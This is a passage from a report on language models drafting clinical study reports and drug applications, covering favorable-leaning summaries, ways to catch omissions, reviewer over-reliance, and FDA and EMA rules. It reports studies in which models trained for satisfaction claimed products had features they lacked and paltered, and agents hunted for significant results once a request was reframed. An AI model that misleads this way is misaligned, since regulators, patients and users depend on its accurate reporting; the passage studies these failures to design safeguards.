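However, the researchers did not give the models any sources, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. Llama's claim is therefore a factual error, but it does not show that a model given the ENDURANCE results would misreport them. The prompt asked for a synopsis of the "development and evolution" of each treatment, with citations. It didn't ask about safety, which may explain why the models left out some of the toxicity findings. Rubinstein and colleagues did not count how often the models left out evidence of benefit,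 so the omissions alone can't show that the models favored the treatments. The paper also gives the Llama version as 3.1 in one place and 2 in another.

### Summaries that became more negative

Other experiments found changes of tone in both directions. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four small or older models summarize 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o Mini then classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The table totals the changes in each direction, counting a change from negative to neutral as more positive.

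| Model | Reviews, more positive | Reviews, more negative | Interviews, more positive | Interviews, more negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

The models did not generally lean toward good news. In the reviews, three of them changed the tone about equally often in each direction, and Phi-3 Mini mostly made it more negative. The most common change was from positive to neutral in the reviews and from negative to neutral in the interviews. If models tend to make text more neutral, they could soften a safety section without favoring the drug, because safety sections report mostly bad news. The same tendency would make an efficacy section sound less impressive. The pattern isn't consistent, though, since 7% to 9% of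 the interviews went from neutral to negative.

One fix that Alessa and colleagues tried was to make Llama 3 8B less likely to choose negative words, which reduced changes of tone in the reviews from 14.5% to 13.6%. The same method would be dangerous in a CSR because it could make the model less likely to write "fatal" in a safety section.

Williams scored summaries of trial registry records for selective reporting, and the scores are weak evidence of a favorable lean. The average was 2.71 out of 3, which Williams takes to suggest that the models tended to present results favorably. But a score of 2 meant only a minor problem, so the average could also be 2.71 if most of the summaries were balanced and the rest slightly one-sided.

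### What could cause a favorable lean

Of the possible causes, sponsor-written text in the input has the most direct evidence, because when Yun and colleagues changed the text, the models' ratings changed too. Making a drafting model less suggestible might help it resist a sponsor's optimistic wording, but it might also make the model pay less attention to a corrected table. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes an intervention inside the models that reduced sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's apparent beliefs at the expense of sound judgment. The intervention also made the models less responsive to other information in the prompt, including corrections from reliable sources.

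Past reports could have a similar effect when a company uses them as templates. A template based on reports about well-tolerated drugs may include the sentence "The drug was generally well tolerated", and a model could keep that sentence in a report on a drug that was not well tolerated. No published experiment appears to have tested this, but it would be easy to test by giving a model the same tables with two templates, one from a drug with few harms and one from a drug with many.

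A third possibility is that models learn favorable wording from the published literature, where it is common. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, 296 of 663 abstracts (44.6%) had possible or probable spin. *Ninety-Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* covers 160 device trials, and 90% of the abstracts did not mention adverse events. A model trained on many such abstracts could learn that trial summaries usually omit harms.

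The idea that drafts lean toward the favorable reading is so far only a hypothesis. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes an experiment in which models would estimate the chances of success of 200 to 500 completed trials from their designs alone. If the models had picked up the literature's optimism, they should overestimate the chances of the trials that failed. The paper reports no results from this experiment.

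Two results suggest that the literature can't be the whole explanation. Claude models were presumably trained on many of the same articles as ChatGPT, but they broadened conclusions much less often. In the study by Yun and colleagues, spin shifted the ratings given by open medical models by 3.41 points, slightly less than the 3.61 points for general open models.

Training on human approval may also make drafts lean toward the favorable reading. Developers often have people compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. According to *PARROT* (2025), an analysis of about 15,000 such comparisons found that matching the user's beliefs made an answer about 6% more likely to be preferred. The effect is small, but training can amplify it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) counts it as sycophancy when a model omits a relevant concern because raising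 it would be uncomfortable.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured the effects of taking this kind of training too far. They used a simulated shop in which an assistant based on Llama 3 8B told customers whether a product had a feature they wanted. The table compares the model before and after training to maximize customers' immediate satisfaction.

| What the assistant knew about the product | Said it had the feature, before training | Said it had the feature, after training |
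|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It did not have the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Nearly all the new errors favored the product. The model's internal probabilities suggested that it could still tell which products had the feature, but its answers no longer depended much on this. In a safety narrative, the middle row would correspond to a draft that describes a patient as recovered when nobody recorded the outcome. The training also increased paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks.

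*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found similar problems in sales pitches written by models trained to win over an audience. One pitch referred vaguely to "high-quality materials", and another contained a made-up claim that a case was silicone.

Both experiments rewarded persuasion much more directly than the makers of commercial models are likely to, and neither involved medicine. But a drug company could create a mild version of the same incentive by fine-tuning its drafting tool on the drafts its staff accepted with the fewest changes.

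The simplest cause of a favorable draft would be the prompt, which might include an instruction to "emphasize the drug's favorable safety profile" or the key messages that the company wants the document to convey. No published experiment appears to have asked models to play down the harms in a study report, but related work suggests that the wording of the request matters. In *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), two AI agents analyzed four political science datasets that had shown little or no effect. The agents refused a direct request for significant results, calling it scientific misconduct, but they searched through different analyses for such results when the prompt described this as a way of reporting uncertainty.

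A company would be more likely to make a polite request of this kind than to ask for misconduct outright. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, every kind of misleading language they studied also became more common when the prompt set the interests of the assistant's institution against the user's. A drafting tool is in much the same position, since it works for the sponsor and the regulator has to rely on what it writes.

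A sponsor may legitimately ask a model to make a good case for approval in the Clinical Overview. The same instruction would be out of place in the safety section of a clinical study report, so a company that keeps one prompt library for all its documents needs to check which prompts it uses for each one.

Researchers could test how much such instructions matter by having a model draft the same safety section from neutral, favorable and unfavorable prompts. *Reporting Under Pressure* includes pressure toward unwarranted negativity for a similar reason, and it scores changes in factual claims separately from changes in tone. That separation would be useful here, because a model might keep every count of deaths correct under all three prompts and still change "three times as many deaths" to "a small number of deaths in both groups".

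## Ways of catching omissions and softened findings

A neutral prompt may make a draft fairer, but someone still has to check it. Most quality control starts from the draft, so it tends to miss omissions. The process below starts from the trial data instead. Researchers have tested several of its parts, mostly on doctors' notes and journal abstracts, but nobody appears to have published a test of the whole process on a regulatory document.

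### A checking process in six steps

1. Before anyone drafts the text, a statistician and a physician list the findings it must contain.
2. Ordinary software copies the numbers from the trial data into labeled slots, and the model writes only the words around them.
3. The drafting tool links each claim to the table row or protocol section that supports it, and a checker follows the links.
4. A person or a second program takes each finding on the list and looks for it in the draft.
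5. A checker compares the wording of each finding with the size of the effect.
6. An expert who did not work on the draft reviews it against the tables.

In the invented trial, with 400 patients in each group, the list's entry for deaths might give the numbers (6 on the drug, 2 on placebo), the source table, the sections that must report them, and the minimum the text must say. A statistical screen can add findings that nobody planned to look for, such as raised liver enzymes in 20 patients against 4 (p ≈ 0.001). It can't replace fixed categories such as deaths, because 6 deaths against 2 gives a p-value of about 0.29, which would not pass the screen. As Study 329 showed, whoever writes the list should also read the investigators' original descriptions of serious events. Anyone who later changes the list should record their name and reason, because otherwise a team could deal with an awkward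 omission by deleting the finding from the list.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the findings | Nothing yet, but it makes omissions countable | Findings that nobody thought to list |
| 2. Fill in the numbers | Miscopied numbers and swapped groups | Errors in the tables, and misleading words around a correct number |
| 3. Link the claims | Unsupported claims and many misstatements | Omissions |
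| 4. Search for each finding | Omissions of listed findings | Unlisted findings, and softened mentions that count as reported |
| 5. Compare the wording | Softening and exaggeration | Findings that the draft never mentions |
| 6. Expert review | Unlisted findings, poor emphasis, unsuitable pooling | Whatever the expert also overlooks |

Steps 2 and 3 are the easiest to automate, but a draft that left out the deaths could pass both. The slots in step 2 can help if the template has one for every required finding. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models notice that text is missing from a document. They did poorly, especially when there were fewer gaps, but improved substantially when a placeholder marked each gap. A checker normally can't add placeholders because it doesn't know where the gaps are. A template can mark them in advance, so an empty slot for deaths would be visible even in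 a fluent paragraph.

### Searching for what is missing

Models are much better at confirming that information is present than at noticing that it is absent. He, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, had 16 models check 150 published trials against CONSORT, a checklist of what a trial report should contain. Experts had classified each of 37 items in every article as adequately reported, inadequately reported or not applicable. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.887 for adequately reported items but only 0.385 for inadequately reported ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 80.6% of all items correctly, but calling every item adequate would have been correct for 69.7%.

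The most frequent systematic error was to treat missing information as "not applicable". If an article did not mention changes to the trial's methods, the models tended to conclude that there had been none, while the experts counted the omission as a reporting failure. By the same reasoning, a model summarizing a CSR with a missing paragraph on deaths would conclude that nobody died. A list based on the tables prevents this, because it already includes the eight deaths.

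The prompt may have contributed to the problem because it called for only the items that were inadequate or not applicable, so any item a model skipped counted as adequate. Requiring an explicit verdict on every item would be safer.

Results from Fox and colleagues support that advice. They made pairs of medical notes that differed by a single error and gave them to eight simple model judges. When the error was an added or altered statement, the judges scored the faulty note below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For omissions the range was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. Asking whether anything important was missing mostly made the judges more likely to flag any note, correct or not. Two of them flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of the correct notes.

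Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge that gave a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps for listing and checking facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that told the model to do both | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The best method still missed almost two-thirds of the faulty notes. Fox works at Composo, an AI evaluation company, but these results would do little to promote it.

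Averaging the checker's verdicts can also hide an omission, because a note contained about 38 facts and one missing fact barely changed the average. With false alarms held at 2.1%, averaging caught 7.6% of the faulty notes, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%. Giving a judge the list of facts and asking for one overall score produced about a third of the improvement, and most of it came from asking about each fact separately.

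Both methods did poorly when the omitted fact was repeated elsewhere in the note. The single prompt caught 53% of the omissions that removed every trace of a fact, but only 7% of those that left it stated somewhere else. CSRs also repeat their main findings. If the synopsis omits deaths that are reported in section 12, a checker that searches the whole report will find them there and fail to flag the omission. The checker should therefore search each section separately.

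Without a fixed list, a long source can produce many flags. Bedi and colleagues built a system that limits the average share of omissions it fails to flag. To stay within that limit on three collections of longer documents, it had to show the reviewer 62% to 72% of the source sentences. The system by Lin and colleagues is cheaper, costing no more than 13 cents per hospital summary and taking about 20 seconds, but only 71 of the 250 possible omissions it proposed were judged meaningful by both clinicians who reviewed them.

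Karkehabadi and colleagues change one fact in the source, such as "six deaths" to "nine deaths", and measure how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the unchanged summary, rather than asking the model for a verdict. The probability should drop if the summary reports the deaths and change little if the summary omits them. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.640 for the best check that used only the text. The result depends partly on how the summary words the fact, and somebody has to choose which facts to change, so this method also needs a list.

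### Comparing the wording with the data

A search for the deaths might accept "a small number of deaths in both groups". To catch the softening, software can calculate the ratio between the two groups' rates for each listed finding, with its 95% confidence interval, and show it beside the sentence. For the invented trial, the results would look like this:

| Finding | Drug rate ÷ placebo rate (95% interval) | Wording to question |
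|---|---|---|
| Serious adverse events | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.7) | "Similar in both groups" |
| Deaths | 3.0 (0.6 to 14.8) | "Similar in both groups" or "the drug tripled the risk" |
| Raised liver enzymes | 5.0 (1.7 to 14.5) | "Isolated elevations" |
| Withdrawals because of adverse events | 2.3 (1.3 to 4.0) | "Generally well tolerated" |

The interval for deaths is too wide to support either phrase in its row. A fair sentence would give both counts and say the trial was too small to settle the question. The checker also needs the counts, because a ratio of 2 can come from two patients against one, which usually means very little.

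Another way to test the wording is to see what a reader would conclude from it. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* did this with the abstracts of 250 cancer trials, 104 of which had missed their primary endpoint. OpenAI's o1 model judged whether each trial had met its endpoint, first from the conclusions alone and then, in a separate round, from the whole abstract. It judged ten of the failed trials successful from the conclusions but not from the full abstract. Of those ten conclusions, six never mentioned the primary endpoint, one stressed a subgroup, and one mixed primary and secondary endpoints without distinguishing them.

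The other two were false positives. Their conclusions clearly named the better treatment but did not say that it was the control, so the model assumed it was the new one. The method can also miss spin. The researchers checked ten randomly chosen failed trials that o1 had classified correctly and found one whose conclusion gave the primary result only for a favorable subgroup. The method detects spin only when the wording misleads the model about the endpoint, so it relies on the same tendency to be misled by spin that is a weakness in a drafting tool.

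The same test would be easy to run on a CSR. A model could read only the synopsis and answer whether the trial met its endpoint, which group had more deaths and which had more liver problems. If an answer contradicted the tables, or the model could not answer, the writer would know which sentence to revise. The prompt should name the control treatment to avoid the two false leads.

### Having a model add the missing items

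A model with access to the full report can also fill gaps in an existing summary. In *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* (Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts of 651 surgical trials using the full articles. Its prompt contained a list of items to include and an instruction not to invent anything. GPT-4o then scored the original and rewritten abstracts on 14 items, for a maximum of 25 points.

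| | Original | 250-word version | 300-word version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score (of 25) | 9.06 | 16.46 | 17.12 |
| Score for reporting harms | 37.3% | 79.6% | 83.6% |
| Average length in words | 262 | 219 | 258 |

The new abstracts scored higher without being longer, so lack of space can't fully explain why the originals left out harms. The result also suggests that a model can include harms much more often when the prompt mentions them explicitly. A minority of abstracts scored lower on some items after rewriting.

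However, the scores measure whether an item is present, not whether it is correct, and the researchers did not check the numbers in all the new abstracts. The harms item is worth only one point, so it cannot distinguish a full account of harms from a brief reassurance. GPT-4o may also score its own work too leniently. On the five abstracts used to develop the scoring, it gave the harms point to two that the experts had given zero. It also scored the original abstracts, so leniency may not explain the whole rise, but the true size of the improvement is uncertain.

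### Planted errors and real omissions

Automated checking has performed very well in some tests. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports on a study in which researchers planted errors in simulated discharge summaries for cancer patients. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the errors and GPT o4-mini-high found 87.8%. Cancer specialists found an average of 47.8%, and Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model that a hospital can run itself, found 35.6%.

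These figures show that a strong model can be a useful second reader, but they probably overstate how well it would find omissions in a CSR. The planted errors included wrong chemotherapy regimens and laboratory values that did not fit the rest of the case. A reader can spot such contradictions by comparing two parts of the same document, but a draft that omits the liver results may contain no contradiction to find. The article also warns about false positives but does not give their rate, which matters because a model could find every error by flagging every line.

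People who plant errors for a test tend to choose clear ones, because they need to know the right answer. Real omissions are often partial or debatable. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove facts completely from notes, 44% of their attempts failed verification, mostly because a trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. They had to exclude those notes, although partial omissions may be common in practice.

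Their single-prompt method flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10. This rule flagged 6.2% of the correct notes in their benchmark, but it would have flagged about 44% of the real notes from commercial products in which a review panel had found no error. A company should therefore set its thresholds using its own past reports rather than a published benchmark.

People also struggle to catch planted errors. In a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of them. They did about equally badly on omissions and false statements, whereas the model judges did worse on omissions.

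### What reviewers change in a draft

Regulators expect people to oversee AI-written text, so the process depends heavily on how well those people review it. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians completed 75 reviews of medical summaries. Without help, they found 50.4% of the omissions. When software flagged likely omissions, they found 60.3%, although that increase could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Either the clinicians or the software caught 79.0% of the omissions in total. Reviews took about as long with the flags (11.3 minutes) as without them (11.4 minutes).

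Spotting an omission helps only if the reviewer corrects it. In an automated check of the edited summaries, omissions fell by similar amounts with and without the flags. The flags may therefore have had little effect on the final text, and a company should record what its reviewers do with each one.

Song, Park and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at editing in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. Six doctors at a hospital in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, then edited AI drafts for the same cases after an hour's break. The researchers found six omissions in the 50 drafts and one invented statement, which described a splint and a dressing the patient never received. Five doctors removed it, but the least experienced did not, despite having already written a note on that patient.

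The researchers did not report whether the doctors restored the six missing items. Instead, they checked the doctors' manual notes and found that 21 of 36 (58%) left out the same items. They took this as a sign that the items were unimportant. That may be right for a discharge note, but it could also mean that the doctors and the model tend to miss the same things, in which case a human reviewer would be a poor safeguard against the model's omissions.

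Blinded raters in the Seoul study scored the edited notes slightly lower for completeness than the untouched drafts (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5), though both scored higher than the manual notes (4.03). Editing made the notes more concise but apparently also removed some useful content. The edited notes were also closer to the drafts than to the doctors' own earlier notes. The doctors spent a median of only 32 seconds writing each edited note, so a CSR team with several weeks should do better, but it too will mostly be revising an existing draft.

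A small randomized trial in Kyoto had more favorable results for editing. In Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, 17 doctors wrote two kinds of document for six simulated eye patients. Eight of them edited drafts by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and nine wrote without AI. Specialists rated each document from 0 to 10 without knowing its source.

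| Document | Edited AI draft | Written by a doctor | Unedited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 7.8 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Referral | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

The drafts scored lowest before editing and highest after. In the main analysis, though, their advantage over documents written by doctors was statistically significant only for referrals. Edited summaries took about a minute less on average and edited referrals about a minute more, but neither effect was clear. Only one specialist rated each case, and two of the five raters had helped write the simulated records. The overall score also doesn't show how many omissions the doctors found.

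### Relying too heavily on the draft

People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, a habit known as automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

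Real drafting tools have a different error rate, and categorizing a mammogram is not much like editing a report. The review describes it as plausible that fluent text makes automation bias worse, but reports no direct test of this. Still, the first ten cases suggest that if a company's new drafting tool does well on a few simple trials, its reviewers may trust it most just as it moves on to harder ones.

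Showing reviewers the reason for an AI suggestion may not protect them from a bad one. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly help. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more when an answer is harder to verify. This is a good reason to link each number to its exact table row, since reviewers who have to search a 300-page file for each one will probably check fewer.

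*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following bad advice from failing to act because the system gave no prompt. The second error is more worrying for omissions, because a reviewer who sees 12 flags may deal with all 12 and never look for a thirteenth problem. Bedi and colleagues saw no sign of this in their small study, where clinicians found another 22.3% of the omissions beyond those the software had flagged.

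One easy precaution is to have the expert read the tables and write down the most important unfavorable findings before opening the draft. The expert's notes can also be used to check the original list.

### How many omissions survive review

Even a fairly good process can leave something out of a long report. Suppose a report has 200 required findings and the model omits each one independently with a probability of 3%. The first draft will then omit an average of 200 × 0.03 = 6 findings. If review catches 80% of the omissions, an average of 1.2 will remain. Each finding has a 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006 chance of being missing at the end, so the chance that at least one is missing is

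1 − (1 − 0.006)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

| Share of omissions that review catches | Average number left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 95% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 70% |
| 95% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 99% | 0.06 | 6% |

Most of the surviving omissions may be minor. If 10 of a report's 200 findings are critical, the chance that at least one of those is still missing after a review that catches 80% of omissions is about 6%. But an application with 20 such reports has 200 critical findings, so the chance that at least one is missing is again 70%.

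A search against the list before the expert review makes a complete report much more likely. If the search cut the model's omission rate from 3% to 0.5%, and the expert still caught 80% of the remaining omissions, the report would be complete 82% of the time instead of 30%. Adding a second reviewer instead of the search would do about as well. If that reviewer independently caught 80% of omissions too, the report would be complete 79% of the time.

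Real omissions are unlikely to be independent. If a filter drops a whole table, ten findings may disappear together. For the same average number of omissions, more reports would be complete, but the incomplete ones would each omit many more findings.

A company can estimate what share of omissions its reviewers catch by having two people review the same draft separately. Suppose the first finds five omissions and the second finds four, including three of the first reviewer's five. The second reviewer's catch rate is 60%, so the estimated total is 4 ÷ 0.6, or about 6.7. Together they have found six, so there is probably about one more. If both reviewers tend to overlook the same kinds of finding, the true total is higher.

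## What FDA and EMA rules require

Even careful review leaves some omissions in a large application, and the sponsor is responsible for them. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a separate accuracy standard for text drafted by a language model, so the ordinary rules on drug applications apply.

### Duties that apply to any author

US regulations require a new drug application to include an integrated summary of all available information about the drug's safety, including demonstrated and potential adverse effects. The applicant must also describe and analyze any other relevant data it has received, from any source in any country, including unpublished papers and studies of other uses of the drug. Four months after filing, it must add any new safety information that could affect the label.

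The penalties depend partly on intent. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to a government agency, or to conceal a material fact by a trick or scheme. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. A medical writer who overlooked a model's mistake would not be guilty of this crime. But FDA can refuse or withdraw approval if an application contains an untrue statement of a material fact, even if nobody meant to deceive.

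A report on the invented trial that swapped the two groups' counts of serious adverse events would contain an untrue statement, whether a person or a language model wrote it. The phrase "generally well tolerated" is harder to call untrue. Omitting the liver results is harder still to penalize, because the sponsor can point out that they are in the tables of the same application. A sponsor can therefore submit every finding, as the rules require, but present some in a way that makes them easy to miss.

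In the EU, Annex I of Directive 2001/83/EC requires a marketing application to include all relevant information, "whether favourable or unfavourable to the product", along with details of any incomplete or abandoned trials. The directive makes the applicant responsible for the accuracy of its documents and data. For medicines authorized through EMA, the European Commission can fine a company up to 5% of its annual EU turnover for serious failures to submit complete and accurate documents. Negligence is enough for a fine, so a company that barely checked a model's draft would have a weak defense.

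The directive also requires qualified experts to draw up and sign the detailed summaries, including the clinical ones. This requirement long predates language models that can draft such documents. It is unclear whether an expert who lightly edits a model's draft has drawn up the summary, though the expert who signs it is equally responsible either way.

The European Commission proposed a replacement for the directive in 2023, and negotiators reached a provisional agreement in December 2025, but the new rules will apply only after a transition period. European Pharmaceutical Review reports that the new legislation allows for wider use of AI across a medicine's life cycle.

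### FDA's draft guidance on AI

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is the agency's main document on how drug companies should use AI. It is a nonbinding draft that covers models that produce information or data to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA asks companies to show that a model is credible for one particular task, which it calls the context of use.

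The process has seven steps. FDA does not apply them to a drafting tool, so the right-hand column below is an illustration.

| FDA's step | What a sponsor might do for a tool that drafts safety sections |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Ask which harms the section has to report, and how they differed between the groups |
| 2. Define the context of use | State that the model drafts from the tables and a medical writer edits the result |
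| 3. Assess the risk | Consider what would happen if the draft left out a harm |
| 4. Plan how to establish credibility | Choose past trials, list their required findings and set a maximum omission rate |
| 5. Carry out the plan | Run the tool and count the errors |
| 6. Document the results | Report the error rates and any departures from the plan |
| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate | Perhaps allow it to draft the text on common events but not on deaths |

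The risk in step 3 combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the answer were wrong, taking into account how likely that outcome is.

In FDA's first example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. The model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, so the risk is high. In the second example, a model checks images of vials for the right volume of an injectable drug. The consequence is high because a wrong volume could lead to dosing errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

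For a tool that drafts safety sections, the consequence of an error could be serious, because a missing liver signal might leave the label without a warning. The model's influence depends on how people check the draft. Searching the original tables for each required finding provides evidence that doesn't come from the model, as measuring the vials does, but editing the draft alone provides no such evidence.

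Higher-risk models need more documentation. For a high-risk model, FDA may request details of its architecture, its training data and how the developer tuned it. Drug companies that use a commercial language model usually don't have all of this information, but they could still test how well the whole tool reports harms.

### Whether the guidance covers drafting

FDA's guidance does not cover AI used for drug discovery or for "operational efficiencies", such as "drafting/writing a regulatory submission". But this exclusion applies only to uses "that do not impact patient safety, drug quality, or the reliability of results" from a study. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) repeats this condition.

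A company could reasonably read this as treating drafting as office work, since FDA lists it alongside internal workflows and resource allocation. The guidance is about AI that produces data, whereas a model drafting a clinical study report describes data that statisticians have already produced. A badly written paragraph does not change the results in the tables, and people review and sign the report before FDA sees it. On this reading, the condition only describes what drafting is normally like.

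Under the other reading, each use of a model has to meet the condition. Reformatting the reference list would easily meet it, but selecting which adverse events to mention might not. Even if every table was correct, an omission could harm patients by delaying the discovery of a harm or keeping it out of the label.

The second reading fits the wording better, because if drafting never affected patient safety, the condition would be redundant for one of FDA's own examples. It also fits another example FDA includes in the guidance, the use of AI to identify, evaluate and process adverse event reports for drugs already on the market. Summarizing one of those reports is much like drafting a safety narrative for a trial, and it would be odd if only the first could affect patients.

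The guidance does not necessarily cover every drafting tool. A company could argue that its checks would stop a faulty draft from affecting patients, but it would need evidence of how many omissions the checks catch. FDA encourages sponsors to ask early if they are unsure whether a use is covered. In a passage on safety monitoring after approval, it also notes that sponsors remain responsible for meeting legal requirements "regardless of the technology utilized".

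### No final version yet

FDA does not appear to have finalized the guidance. In June 2026, FDA still listed it as a draft "not for implementation", and FDA's entry in the US health department's guidance database still listed it as a draft in July. The scope clause therefore remains as FDA wrote it in January 2025.

Tala Fakhouri, one of the contacts named on the draft, has since left FDA for the research company Parexel. In July 2026 Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that the agency's policies on sponsors' use of AI had not changed and probably would not. Fakhouri said even the fastest new guidance would probably take a year, which is "very slow" for AI.

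Under an executive order, US agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In November 2026, FDA (2026) published a page that collects its resources under the new name. Companies looking for rules on drafting tools may need to search for both terms.

Some advice on AI-generated text goes further than FDA's draft guidance. *Navigating the FDA After the Storm To Advance Drug Candidates*, an opinion article in BioSpace, says FDA suggests that sponsors specify the question and the data source in advance and then check the text for accuracy. These precautions are sensible and resemble the steps in the draft guidance, but FDA does not present them there as rules for drafting text.

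### EMA on generated text

EMA addresses generated text more directly, but mainly for product information, which includes the EU equivalent of the US label. In a short section on these documents, EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) tells companies to use AI "under close human supervision" when they draft, edit, translate or review them. Because language models can produce plausible text that is wrong or incomplete, companies also need a quality review before they submit the text.

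EMA warns that generated text may be incomplete, but the review it describes has to ensure that the text is "both factually and syntactically correct". A draft that left out a finding of raised liver enzymes could meet that standard, so a company that took the warning seriously would also have to check that no required findings were missing.

The section does not mention CSRs, safety narratives or integrated summaries, but other parts of the paper may apply to them. EMA holds applicants responsible for ensuring that their models, datasets and data processing are fit for purpose. It describes systems that substantially affect regulators' decisions as having "high regulatory impact", and advises companies to talk to regulators early if a system might affect the assessment of a drug's benefits and risks. A tool that drafts the main safety summary could meet that description.

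EMA applies a stricter rule to models that transform, analyze or interpret data within a clinical trial, which it treats as part of the statistical analysis. In late-stage trials, the sponsor has to describe and freeze these models before anyone learns which treatment each patient received. Copying "20 of 400 patients had raised liver enzymes" is hardly interpreting data, but adding "these elevations were not clinically meaningful" is, in the ordinary sense of the word. EMA probably had statistical models in mind, and it does not tell sponsors to freeze their drafting tools. Still, the example is a good reason to keep a drafting model from adding judgments that no statistician or physician has made.

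If the use of a model in a trial has high regulatory impact and EMA has not qualified the method, regulators may ask for the full model architecture, development logs and training data. A company that uses another firm's model may be unable to supply all of these, a problem that also arises under FDA's guidance.

### Joint principles and other guidance

On January 14, 2026, the FDA and EMA published ten principles for good AI practice in drug development. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice*, lists the first four as human-centric design, a risk-based approach, adherence to relevant standards and a clear context of use.

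The principles do little to settle whether drafting is covered. In its notice, FDA (2026) describes them as covering AI used "for generating evidence", which, like the 2025 draft, leaves open whether a model that writes about evidence also generates it. EMA calls the principles broad guidance, and the law firm McGuireWoods notes in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* that they are "not formal industry guidance". Both agencies may build on them later.

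The EU AI Act is unlikely to fill the gap. Its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) concludes that most uses of AI in developing and monitoring medicines fall outside that class.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), whose working groups have shaped many drug safety standards, also published a report in 2025 on AI in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs for adverse effects. The report's nonbinding principles include human oversight, transparency, and evidence that a system is valid and robust. Because pharmacovigilance involves processing reports on individual patients, the principles are more relevant to safety narratives than to the efficacy sections of a CSR.

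### Disclosure of AI drafting

Neither FDA's draft guidance nor EMA's reflection paper has a general requirement that sponsors disclose that a language model drafted part of a submission. A regulator may learn of it if the sponsor treats the tool as a model that needs a credibility assessment, or if an inspector asks. But a sponsor that considers drafting to be office work can conclude that it has nothing to report.

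Reviewers would benefit from knowing which sections a model drafted, whether it worked from the original tables or a filtered version, and whether anyone checked the final text against a list of required findings. For example, a reviewer who learned that the software had removed events with a frequency below 1% would know to look for rare harms in the full tables. A general statement that the company used AI would not help much, because if most companies use drafting tools, most applications will include the same statement.

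Disclosure could also lead reviewers to trust human-written sections too much. Details of how those sections were checked would also be useful.

### FDA's own language model

FDA reviewers can use their own language model, Elsa, to summarize sponsors' submissions. At first, staff had to upload documents to it. In May 2026, FDA launched Elsa 4.0 and combined more than 40 sources of application and submission data in a platform called HALO. FDA also began connecting Elsa to HALO so that staff could query the data directly. The new version of Elsa can generate documents, analyze numbers and search large collections of files.

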